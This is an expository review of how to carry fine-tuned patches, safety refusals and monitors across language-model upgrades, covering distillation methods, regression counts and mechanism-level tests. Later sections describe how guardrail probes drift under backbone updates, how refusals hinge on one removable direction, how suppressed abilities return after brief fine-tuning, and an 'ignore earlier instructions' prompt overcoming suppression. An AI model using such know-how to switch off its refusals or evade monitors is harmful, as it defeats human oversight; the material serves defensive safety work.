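Ordinary distillation, with α = 1 and β = 0, achieved most of the reduction in regressions. Training the new model to match the old one only on examples the old one got right worked much less well. Yan and colleagues suggest that the new model has to learn the old one's behaviour from all the examples before it can reproduce the correct answers.

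At β = 20, both error and negative flips were worse than with no distillation. One likely cause is that a large distillation weight makes each training step too big. Li and Hoiem suspected something similar when an overly large λ hurt performance on both their old and new tasks. A developer who raises λ in the combined loss should therefore also retune the learning rate.

Focal distillation also reduced negative flips when the architecture changed. In an update from an 18-layer network to a 50-layer one, it cut them from 4.89 to 2.90 per cent but raised the new model's error from 25.85 to 26.32 per cent.

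Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips further by averaging the outputs of several models. When the old and new systems each combined 16 networks, the negative flip rate fell to 1.70 per cent. Running 16 large language models for every request would rarely be practical.

### MUSCLE's compatibility adapter

MUSCLE applies the same idea to language models with LoRA adapters, and it comes close to the setting of an upgrade. Echterhoff and colleagues first train an ordinary task adapter on the new base. They then copy it and train the copy further as a compatibility adapter, using both the old and the new task models as fixed teachers. For each token in the training text,

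- if the student's most likely token is correct, it learns to match the new task model's probabilities;
- if it is wrong, it learns to match the old task model's probabilities.

The model that the student is trained to match at each position can change as it learns. If the correct next token is "Paris" and the student prefers "Lyon", training moves the student towards the old model's probabilities at that position. Once the student prefers "Paris", training moves it towards the new task model's probabilities instead.

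The method needs the labelled training text because it requires the correct token. After training, only the new model has to run. Some results follow in per cent, with negative flips as a share of all items. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

| Test and update | Old model accuracy | New model, ordinary adapter | New model, MUSCLE | Flips, ordinary | Flips, MUSCLE |
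|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, Llama 1 to 2 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 79.5 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| PIQA, Llama 1 to 2 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 79.3 | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| HellaSwag, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 69.8 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| GSM8K, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 30.0 | 48.2 | 50.7 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| GSM8K, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 3.4 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Much of the 40 per cent reduction in flips in the first row, which Echterhoff and colleagues emphasise, comes from higher accuracy. Yan and colleagues' relative rate, which adjusts for accuracy, falls by about a fifth, from about 52 to 41 per cent. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the adapter combined knowledge from two separately trained models. The extra round of training may also have helped.

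MUSCLE worked best when the old and new models were about equally accurate. In the last row, the old model could solve almost nothing, and aligning the new model with it lowered accuracy by three points and hardly changed the flip rate.

The rule for choosing a teacher does not depend on whether the old model is correct. On PIQA, this rule reduced flips by 34 per cent. Matching the old model on every token reduced them by 26 per cent, and following it only where it was correct reduced them by 20 per cent.

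Echterhoff and colleagues didn't test updates that change the tokenizer, so their method doesn't apply directly to most upgrades between model generations. They also warn that the method could transfer the old model's biases, which they didn't measure.

### FlipGuard

Right and wrong are harder to define for open-ended answers. FlipGuard, by Zhu and colleagues, uses preferences instead. It addresses the regressions that appear when a developer takes a model already fine-tuned on good answers and trains it further on human preferences. The loss is

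loss = (preference-training loss) + γ · (1 if the answer has got worse, otherwise 0) · KL(starting model ‖ current model)

The test for "worse" depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning with a reward model, which scores answers, an answer is worse if it scores clearly below the starting model's answer to the same prompt. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the penalty applies if the current model gives the preferred answer a lower probability than the starting model did. For example, the penalty applies if that answer's log-probability falls from −20 to −23, but not if it rises to −18.

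The method keeps the starting model fixed and needs the preference data but no new labels. In practice, Zhu and colleagues replace the KL term with ordinary training on the better answer, with γ set to 0.005 or 0.01.

They counted a negative flip whenever a judge preferred the starting model's answer. These are the rates on two datasets, in per cent, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge:

| Dataset and training method | No penalty | Penalty on every example | FlipGuard |
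|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general instructions), reinforcement learning | 26.5 | 29.3 | 24.1 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 39.9 | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| Summarisation, reinforcement learning | 38.2 | 32.2 | 23.0 |
| Summarisation, DPO | 48.2 | 34.1 | 23.1 |

FlipGuard had the lowest flip rate in all eight comparisons with this judge, but the absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. For UltraFeedback with DPO and no penalty, the flip rate was 24.1 per cent with Llama 3 70B as the judge and 55.9 per cent with a reward model. Developers should compare flip rates only when they come from the same judge.

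The penalty also protected a skill that the preference data didn't target. DPO on UltraFeedback cut GSM8K accuracy from 39.9 to 5.5 per cent, but with FlipGuard it fell only to 24.7 per cent. Penalising every example gave 24.0 per cent, so almost all the benefit came from the penalty itself, not from applying it selectively. Selectivity mattered more with reinforcement learning, where accuracy was 39.0 per cent with FlipGuard and 34.2 per cent when every example was penalised.

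In these tests, the starting and final models share a base. For an upgrade, the old patched model could replace the starting model. The developer would compare the probability each model gives to a whole preferred answer, which doesn't require the tokens to match. This should be possible even after a generation change, but it remains untested.

### Staying close in the weights

These methods all constrain outputs, but a developer can also limit how far the weights move. The simplest penalty is the kind ReLoRA uses, (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ holds the starting weights. It penalizes changes to all weights equally, although some weights matter far more than others.

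Elastic weight consolidation, introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), weights the penalty by importance:

penalty = (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the right answer with respect to weight i, measured on the behaviour the developer wants to protect. A large Fᵢ means that small changes to weight i would affect those answers. If one weight has F = 10 and another has F = 0.1, moving the first by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 1.

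In a replication with the same title, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on altered versions of the same handwritten digits, one after another. The penalty substantially reduced forgetting but made each new version slightly harder to learn. Applying it to a language model takes a lot of storage and computation, since F has one entry for every weight. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites both as reasons such penalties are hard to apply to large models. AlphaEdit takes a related but stricter approach by restricting edits to the null space, which rules out certain changes to the weights instead of penalising them.

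Li and Hoiem compared the plain penalty on weight changes with their own method, Learning without Forgetting, which penalizes changes in the model's outputs. The weight penalty gave results between those of freezing the shared layers and ordinary fine-tuning, and Learning without Forgetting did better. They reason that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, which a penalty on outputs measures directly.

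Weight interpolation corrects the movement after training. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied text classifiers whose developers add training data over time. They fine-tuned the old model on the old and new data together, then moved the result part of the way back:

θ = α · θ_old + (1 − α) · θ_new

A larger α gives fewer negative flips, but if α is too large, the model loses the accuracy gained from the new data. In all but one experiment, Schumann and colleagues found a value that reduced flips and kept the new accuracy. The best results cut flips to about a third. The method adds no computation when the model runs, and the developer can try many values of α without retraining.

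A variant uses the same importance measure F to decide how far each weight moves back:

θ = [ α · F · θ_old + (1 − α) · θ_new ] / [ α · F + (1 − α) ]

If α = 0.5 and a weight's old and new values are 1 and 2, then F = 3 gives a result of 1.25, close to the old value, while F = 0.1 gives about 1.91.

Schumann and colleagues kept the same pretrained model throughout, so their results don't cover a change of base. After a base model is updated, interpolating towards the old patched model would also bring back part of the old base. Interpolating between the unpatched new base and the new patched model is probably safer. For a LoRA adapter, this means multiplying BA by a number between zero and one, which weakens both the patch and its side effects.

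### Which methods fit an upgrade?

The methods differ most in what they need from the old model. Some entries below are inferences from how a method works, because few of these papers tested a change of base model.

| Method | What training stays close to | Data it needs | After a generation change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | Outputs of the new base | Prompts only, for the retention part | Works, because both models share a tokenizer |
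| Focal distillation | Outputs of the old model, especially correct ones | Labelled examples | Works for tasks with fixed answers |
| MUSCLE | Outputs of the old and new task models | Labelled training text | Needs a way to match tokens |
| FlipGuard | The old model's probability of the better answer | Preferred answers, or a reward model | Possible in principle |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights of the new base | Examples of what to protect | Can protect the new base but not the old patch |
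| Weight interpolation | The old weights | Labelled examples to choose α | Impossible between old and new models |

A developer with few labels could therefore use distillation for the patch and Learning without Forgetting's approach for everything else, which amounts to the combined loss.

### Does on-policy training forget less?

Work from 2026 suggests that forgetting also depends on whether the student is trained on its own text (on-policy) or on text from a teacher or a person (off-policy).

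*Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) compares off-policy and on-policy training of Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, measuring the average change on six general benchmarks. The average fell by about 6.6 points with off-policy training, whether the student learned from the text alone or from the teacher's probabilities, and by 4.47 points with on-policy training. It fell by 1.38 points with a mixed method, in which the student writes most of the text and the teacher supplies selected tokens. This method also gave the highest chemistry accuracy, 73.5 per cent.

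The same comparison on Qwen3-4B showed almost no forgetting with any method. The paper attributes this to the model's heavy earlier training towards the same benchmarks. The benefit of on-policy training may therefore depend on the base model, so a developer should check for forgetting before adopting it.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programming. Its on-policy method learned the task better and forgot less than training on answers the same teacher had written in advance.

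One plausible explanation is that training on the student's own text requires smaller changes. If a teacher's answer contains a token to which the student gives a probability of 0.01, ordinary training strongly raises that probability every time the token appears. In on-policy training, the student generates that token only about once in 100 attempts, so most updates involve tokens it was already likely to generate. The drawback, as with new facts, is that rare behaviour such as the battery warning may receive too little training.

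Researchers disagree about whether the amount a model changes during fine-tuning predicts how much it forgets. According to Sheng and Lu's summary of two 2025 studies, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models predicted forgetting well, but Howard Chen and colleagues found it an inconsistent predictor. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) aims to explain theoretically why on-policy self-distillation and off-policy fine-tuning cause different amounts of forgetting.

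These experiments use self-distillation, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt, so its answers already resemble the student's. An old patched model has a different base, so using it as the teacher may pull the student further from its usual answers and may reduce forgetting less.

*Learning without Overwriting* also cites a 2024 finding by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning when they trained models to follow programming instructions. So a developer who distils into an adapter may have some protection against forgetting even without a retention term.

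### Preserving old errors

The obvious objection to all these methods is that a model trained to agree with its predecessor will also repeat its mistakes. Yan and colleagues' results give some support to this. Their error and flip rates imply the number of positive flips, because the change in accuracy equals positive flips minus negative flips:

| Update | Negative flips, untreated | Negative flips, focal distillation | Positive flips, untreated | Positive flips, focal distillation |
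|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same network trained twice | 6.4 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| 18 layers to 50 layers | 4.9 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 6.8 |
| 18 layers to 50 layers, with twice the data | 3.6 | 2.3 | 15.1 | 9.5 |

In every row, focal distillation prevented more corrections than regressions. In the last row, it reduced negative flips by about 1.2 points and positive flips by 5.6 points. That tradeoff may be acceptable when other software depends on the old answers, but it defeats the purpose of an upgrade meant to fix errors.

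Reducing negative flips doesn't always reduce positive flips. When MUSCLE was used for the move from Llama 1 to Llama 2, negative flips on HellaSwag fell, and the same calculation gives 12.9 per cent positive flips, compared with 10.4 per cent for the ordinary adapter. This may be because MUSCLE also trains the student to match the new task model, and stops matching it to the old one wherever the student is already correct.

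A developer using the combined loss can reduce the problem by choosing the target for each prompt. If the old patched model is known to be wrong and the new base is right, the prompt belongs in the retention term. If both are wrong, the developer can supply the correct answer or drop the prompt. The developer can start by labeling only the prompts on which the two models disagree. In the example of 1,000 items, 230 changed between right and wrong, and at most 60 more changed from one wrong answer to another, so a person would check at most 290. Checking only these prompts misses errors that both models share, but copying the old model doesn't make those errors worse.

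Some patches, such as those that record one user's taste in films or a company's writing style, have no errors in this sense. For these, the old patched model may be the best available standard, and the developer has to ask the user whether they still want the old behaviour.

### Can a developer predict which answers will regress?

Testing would take less work if some signal identified the risky answers in advance. Sheng and Lu looked for such a signal in six real updates from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using models of seven to nine billion parameters. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

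Some of their signals come from a single model, such as the new model's confidence in its answer. Others compare versions, such as likelihood drift, which measures the difference between the likelihoods the old and new models assign to the same text. They measured how much each signal improved predictions based on the new model's confidence alone. They scored predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen negative flip ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

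No signal worked best on every task. Confidence was the strongest signal for multiple-choice questions and was usually enough for simple mathematics. On harder mathematics, comparing the two models' likelihoods improved predictions for three of the five main updates. This comparison helped most often in programming, where a model can write a fluent and confident answer that fails the tests. Combining several signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone.

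The old model's uncertainty didn't reliably predict flips either. Across the five main updates, its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 0.44 to 0.64 on the HumanEval programming problems. The HumanEval flips therefore weren't mainly on problems the old model was uncertain about.

Regressions were also harder to predict without labels. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence predicted them with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old model had answered correctly, but only 0.59 to 0.63 across all questions. Low confidence probably identifies questions that the new model gets wrong, including many that aren't regressions because the old model also got them wrong.

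Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. Of the three cases they describe in detail, only the move from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 on HumanEval gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, or about three of the 164 problems. They had chosen the signal after seeing the results. In other cases, returning to the old model discarded too many of the new model's correct answers.

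A developer therefore can't safely test only the answers that look risky. It is more dependable to run a fixed set of in-scope prompts with verified answers through both models and count the flips. The set also has to be large enough, because even if 300 items produce no negative flips, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. Prompts outside the scope need a separate count of flips relative to the untouched new base.

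## What does copying the behaviour fail to copy?

Accuracy, divergence and negative flips all measure outputs. A new model can score well on them while computing its answers differently from the old patched model. The argument that this matters has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different internal computations give the same outputs on a finite set of prompts.
2. Distillation trains the new model only to match the old one's outputs on such a set.
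3. Agreement on those prompts therefore doesn't establish that the two models work the same way, or that they will agree on other prompts.

The copy can disagree with the original on prompts outside the set because the set has gaps, such as the missing battery warning. It can also disagree because it produces the behaviour through a different mechanism, and adding more prompts of the same kind may not reveal this.

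### Same outputs, different computation

The function "exclusive or" outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either holds. The two methods give the same output for all four possible inputs, but their intermediate values differ. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists 56 logical formulas for this function and finds that four of them map validly onto a single small network. So even seeing every weight may not be enough to arrive at a unique description of the mechanism.

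*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two networks that give identical output probabilities at a chosen delay after the input. One has four noisy units that read one another, and the other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

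Trained networks also differ in this way. He and colleagues measured the size of a circuit, a small set of components that carries the information a task needs. They ran a network on two inputs with different right answers, copied the activity of a few components from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer switched. The circuit size is the smallest number of components that switches the answer more than 90 per cent of the time. Thirty small recurrent networks all learned to tell with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, but the circuit had two components in ten of them, three in nineteen and four in one. Circuit size also varied across three language models from one family, each at least 99.9 per cent accurate at recalling capital cities. The circuit was two attention heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter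 models.

A different number of heads doesn't prove a different method, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures implement the same function in Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes up to 1.4 billion parameters. Two models can therefore use different parts to carry out the same algorithm. A matching algorithm may be enough to predict whether a patch will generalise as before, but a monitoring tool that reads one particular layer needs the parts to match as well.

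### Does training favour the teacher's method?

The distillation loss depends only on outputs, but the student's starting weights and architecture also affect its method and could lead it to one like the teacher's. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) looked for this similarity between GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2, which has half as many layers, as they continued a sequence of numbers scattered through a text.

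The student kept much of the teacher's method. It had counterparts for the heads that find the numbers, move them to the end of the text and work out the next one. It had no counterpart for a head that detects repeated elements, and it had merged the work of two feed-forward modules into one. It also depended more on each head it kept. The table shows the percentage by which the model's preference for the right number over a wrong one fell when Haskins and Adams disabled the head.

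| What the head does | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the numbers | 33.2 | 87.7 |
| Moves them to the end of the text | 41.6 | 72.8 |
| Works out the next number | 34.9 | 77.6 |

In a larger pair, Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-billion-parameter student, disabling components also did about 2.6 times as much damage to the student as to the teacher, on average. Haskins and Adams attribute this fragility to the students' smaller size, which leaves less room for backup components. A new base is often as large as the old one or larger, so this result may not carry over to upgrades. Components could still merge or disappear, but nobody seems to have compared circuits before and after moving a patch.

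Haskins and Adams also devised a score for internal similarity, and they argue that a gap in task performance is a poor guide to it. On the number task, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.95 although the two models' preferences for the right answer differed by 2.20. A BERT pair scored lower, at 0.89, although its gap was only 0.88. This comparison only weakly supports their claim, because the BERT models could barely do the task, which left little room for a gap. The score is also hard to interpret, since GPT-2 and DistilBERT scored 0.77 even though they aren't teacher and student.

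A developer could also train the new model to match the patched model's internals. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a term to the loss that aligns the student's components with the teacher's, and reports better results than training on outputs alone. To use this method for an upgrade, the developer would first have to find which components of the old model implement the patch and which ones in the new base correspond to them.

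### Students that don't match the outputs

Distillation often fails to make even the student's outputs match the teacher's. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a 56-layer image classifier into a network with the same architecture. The student could in principle have matched the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. Yet the two networks chose the same label for fewer than 80 per cent of test images, even when the student was trained with the largest set of extra synthetic images.

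Too few training images turned out not to be the main cause, because the student didn't match the teacher on the images it trained on either. In a simpler test with a 20-layer network, agreement on the training images was 79.0 per cent after 300 passes through the data and 83.3 per cent after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones:

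starting weights = λ · (teacher's weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights)

With λ at 0.25 or below, training got stuck in a poor solution. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference to agreement.

This suggests that a close match is easier after a refresh, when the new base may still be near the old one, than after a generation change. That inference comes from small image classifiers and may not hold for language models, because a pretrained language model with a new adapter starts from a much better position than a random network, even when its weights are far from the teacher's.

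*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement between student and teacher always fell short of 100 per cent. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested language models on mathematics and instruction following. Distillation made the students' answers more like the teacher's than ordinary fine-tuning did, but the resemblance was only weakly related to the students' performance. Developers therefore can't judge faithfulness by accuracy, as Heirloom's negative flips also showed.

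### Style without the knowledge behind it

Some kinds of behaviour are much easier to copy than others. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Tests of factual knowledge gave a different picture. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a set of questions about facts found in Wikipedia:

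| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, no imitation | 20 |
| LLaMA 13B, trained on general conversations | 15 |
| LLaMA 13B, trained on about 6,000 examples of similar questions | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

LLaMA learned ChatGPT's manner of answering. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did too 13 per cent of the time before training and 81 per cent of the time after training on 150 million tokens. The raters apparently mistook fluent, confident and well-organised answers for correct ones.

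ChatGPT knew far more than these students did, but after an upgrade the new base usually knows more than the old model, so missing knowledge is less of a danger. The improvement from targeted training fits Heirloom's success on narrow tasks. The warning about evaluation still applies, because raters who compare the old and new models by general impression may pass a student that has picked up only the patch's tone.

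Gudibande and colleagues found that the student models also learned from ChatGPT to decline questionable requests, which made their output less toxic. The surface behaviour of a safety patch is therefore among the easier things to copy.

### Refusals on top of an intact ability

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what remains inside a model after such copying. They studied unlearning, the removal of an ability from a trained model. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. They also trained an "oracle" model with the same architecture on only the English half. The oracle represents ideal removal because it never learned Korean.

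They then distilled the oracle into two students, using KL divergence on both English and Korean text. One started from random weights and the other from the model that knew Korean. Both students' divergence from the oracle fell towards zero. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on Korean for 500 steps at ten different learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery at each point.

| Model | Starting point | Speed of relearning Korean |
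|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random weights, trained on English only | Slow |
| Student of the oracle | Random weights | About as slow |
| Student of the oracle | The model that knew Korean | Much faster |

The two students gave nearly the same outputs, so comparing their outputs before the fine-tuning would have missed the difference. A second experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter model, showed the same pattern.

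An oracle is rarely available, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary unlearning methods. One of these trains the model to be maximally uncertain on the unwanted material. It cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to about 1 per cent, and accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88 to about 80 per cent. Fine-tuning quickly restored the lost ability. When they distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialised student, the student behaved the same way but relearned much more slowly.

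They also tried a compromise, called UNDO, that avoids starting from nothing. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · (suppressed weights) + α · β · (random noise)

A larger α makes relearning slower but requires more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. The result was less clear on Gemma 2 2B, a real pretrained model. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off.

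The paper's title could mislead a developer planning an upgrade. Distillation removed the ability lastingly because the student began without it and the teacher's outputs didn't supply it. But a new base model, pretrained on a vast body of text, probably has the knowledge already, perhaps more of it than the old base had. It therefore resembles the student that knew Korean. Training it to copy the old model's refusals would probably produce a model that refuses but keeps the ability, which a short fine-tuning run could bring back.

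This last step is an inference. Lee and colleagues used small models they had trained themselves, and no study seems to have distilled a safety patch into a real new release and then run relearning tests. But their experiment matches an upgrade in one respect, because the oracle and the model that knew Korean came from separate training runs.

How much the developer loses depends on the old patch. If it only suppressed the ability, the old patched model was vulnerable too, and the upgrade may make little difference. The loss is greater if the developer had used a method like UNDO to remove the ability robustly, because that robustness is in the old weights and copying the old model's answers doesn't transfer it.

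*DUET* (2026) trains a student on the outputs of a teacher whose prompt instructs it to withhold certain knowledge. In a test with 500 questions about Harry Potter, a prompt asking the model to ignore earlier instructions overcame the teacher's suppression but had little effect on the student. Distillation can therefore make suppression harder to bypass with a prompt, but this test doesn't show that the student has lost the knowledge.

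### Monitors built for the old model

Developers also build tools that work on a model's internals. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, for instance to flag harmful requests. It computes a score w · h + b from the vector h and raises a flag if the score reaches a threshold. The developer fits w, b and the threshold to one model.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, left guardrail probes unchanged across 16 public model updates. They had set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts. In 11 of 18 tests, the update changed that rate by a factor of two or more, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. AUROC, the usual quality measure, did not reveal these shifts. Here it measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, and it never changed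 by more than 0.0058 in these tests.

If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If the update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average, and about 15 per cent of benign prompts exceed it. Harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount, so the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, does not change.

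Resetting the threshold is an easy repair. When Shire and Kim did this using stored benign prompts, the average rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. However, checking how many harmful prompts the probe still catches requires labelled harmful examples.

Sometimes the ranking fails too. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after a little fine-tuning on refusals. Storing the weights at lower precision caused no comparable loss. Shire and Kim likewise found that safety-oriented fine-tuning shifted the flag rate more than the same amount of general fine-tuning did. Carrying over a safety patch may therefore be one of the changes most likely to disrupt a safety monitor.

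None of the updates in Shire and Kim's main tests changed the number of layers or the width of the internal vectors. If a new model generation changes the width, the old probe has the wrong number of weights and can't run, so the failure is obvious.

Findings about circuits can also go out of date without any visible change in behaviour. Using a stricter threshold of 95 per cent, He and colleagues saw the circuit for a simple grammatical task in one GPT-2-sized model grow from two heads to three and then shrink back to two over the second half of training. An auditor who traced a behaviour to particular heads in the old model would have to trace it again in the new one.

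The same goes for a safety edit. In five instruction-tuned models that refused 65 to 91 per cent of a set of harmful requests, He and colleagues found a single direction in the internal vectors that nearly all the refusals depended on. With that direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4 per cent. Counting refusals doesn't detect this dependence, so two models with the same refusal rate could differ greatly in how easily someone with access to the weights can switch their refusals off.

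### Translating directions between models

Instead of rebuilding these tools, a developer can try to translate them. The usual method runs the same neutral text through both models and fits a linear map from the old model's vectors to the new one's:

h_new ≈ M · h_old + c

A steering direction is a vector v that a developer adds to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. Adding v in the old model corresponds to adding M·v in the new one, where M maps the old model's vectors to the new one's. A probe only reads vectors, so to reuse an old probe w, the developer fits a second map, N, from the new model's vectors back to the old one's. Applying w to the translated vector N·h_new gives the same score as applying Nᵀw to h_new, apart from a constant.

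Suppose the new model doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. A steering direction (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), but a probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 2), so two vectors that were identical now point in quite different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) compares how well each kind of vector transfers under its own rule. It notes that a successful transfer shows what a direction does in the new model, but doesn't show that the two models represent the concept identically.

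Results vary with the concept and the pair of models:

- *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) translated steering directions into a Llama model from a library of concepts built on Google's Gemma. With the best type of map, a rotation, they scored on average 5.6 points below directions computed in the Llama model itself.
- *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used directions from a smaller model to steer a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.
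- *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved directions that make a model answer in a given language. They worked well for some languages and not for others, and directions for following format instructions transferred less well.
- *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) moved a direction that controls refusal. It had a strong effect in larger models of the same family and a much weaker one in two models from another family.

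A transfer can succeed even when the translated direction has low similarity to the new model's own. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.18 to 0.29 for directions derived from text, yet the translated directions steered the target models towards the intended emotions. The developer should therefore judge a translated direction by its effect on the new model's behaviour.

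A probe still needs revalidation even if the updated model's vectors are mapped back to the old model's. When Shire and Kim tried this, the AUROC was preserved, but with one common type of map the false alarm rate at the old threshold missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test.

These methods suit a monitor, or a patch that reduces to a single vector. A patch that encodes someone's taste in films probably doesn't reduce to one, so its owner would still need distillation or retraining.

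### Do the mechanisms need to match?

Users encounter only a model's behaviour, so a person whose film tags are as good as before has lost nothing if the new model computes them differently. Retraining from the original data doesn't preserve the mechanism either, and few people would count that against it. Sometimes the old mechanism isn't worth keeping. Haskins and Adams found a feed-forward module in GPT-2 that pushed the model towards the wrong number, and the student model had no equivalent. And if several descriptions fit the same network equally well, "the same mechanism" may not be well defined.

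This reply is convincing for patches that matter only in ordinary use, but weaker when the developer relies on something that ordinary use doesn't test. A refusal has to hold against people trying to get round it, and it may have to survive fine-tuning by customers. A probe works only if the internals it reads still have the structure it was built for. In these cases the developer can test whether the new model has the particular property that the patch or monitor depends on, and the rest of the mechanism doesn't need to match.

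### Tests that narrow the gap

Testing on unfamiliar inputs takes the least work. As with an edited fact, the developer holds back whole kinds of prompt, such as another language, a much longer conversation or a request buried in a document, and compares the new model with the old patched one on each. If the two models produce the same answers on familiar prompts but compute them differently, they are most likely to disagree on these. The test covers only a sample of behaviour, so it can reveal a difference but can't prove that there is none.

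Further fine-tuning shows how easily a change can be undone. To test a suppressed ability, the developer can briefly train a copy of the new model on the unwanted material, as Lee and colleagues did, trying several learning rates and recording how fast the ability returns. A second run on harmless data shows whether the patch survives ordinary customisation, which erased many factual edits in the experiments on edited models.

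Causal interventions come closest to testing the mechanism. The developer changes something inside the model, for example by removing a direction or swapping the activity of a few attention heads, and checks whether the patched behaviour changes as it did in the old model. In experiments by He and colleagues, it took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions to show that a small set of heads was enough for a task, and 100,000 to 300,000 to show that no single head or pair of heads was enough.

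He and colleagues simulated the common practice of testing every candidate set on the same prompts and taking the best score. When the true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice supported false claims 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. The remedy is to choose the candidate on one set of prompts and test it on another.

The developer should run the same tests on the old patched model before retiring it. Otherwise, if the new model's refusals disappear after 50 steps of fine-tuning, the developer can't tell whether the upgrade weakened the patch or the patch was always that easy to remove.

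## What happens over several upgrades in a row?

A developer can carry a patch through several upgrades in two ways. One is to chain the migrations, using each migrated model as the teacher for the next. The other is to return to the source at every upgrade, so that each new base model learns from the original training data, the edit request or the first patched model.

Both designs take about one training run per upgrade. A chain needs only the latest patched model, so the developer can delete everything older. Returning to the source requires the developer to keep records, or an old model that still runs, for as long as anyone uses the patch.

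### How errors add up in a chain

In a chain of distillations, each student can learn only what its immediate teacher still does. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 13 per cent of correct answers when they distilled adapters across a Qwen3-4B refresh. If each migration lost that share of the remaining correct answers and none were recovered, three migrations would leave 0.87 × 0.87 × 0.87, or about 66 per cent, of the original correct answers.

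Real upgrades also correct some of the old model's wrong answers, so this isn't a forecast. On that refresh, accuracy fell only from 58.9 to 58.1 per cent, so the new model must have corrected roughly 17 per cent of the answers the old one got wrong. The table gives the percentage of the first model's correct answers that are still correct, and shows how much this depends on such assumptions.

| Assumption | One upgrade | Two | Three |
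|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, nothing regained | 87 | 76 | 66 |
| Chain, each upgrade corrects 17 per cent of wrong answers | 87 | 78 | 72 |
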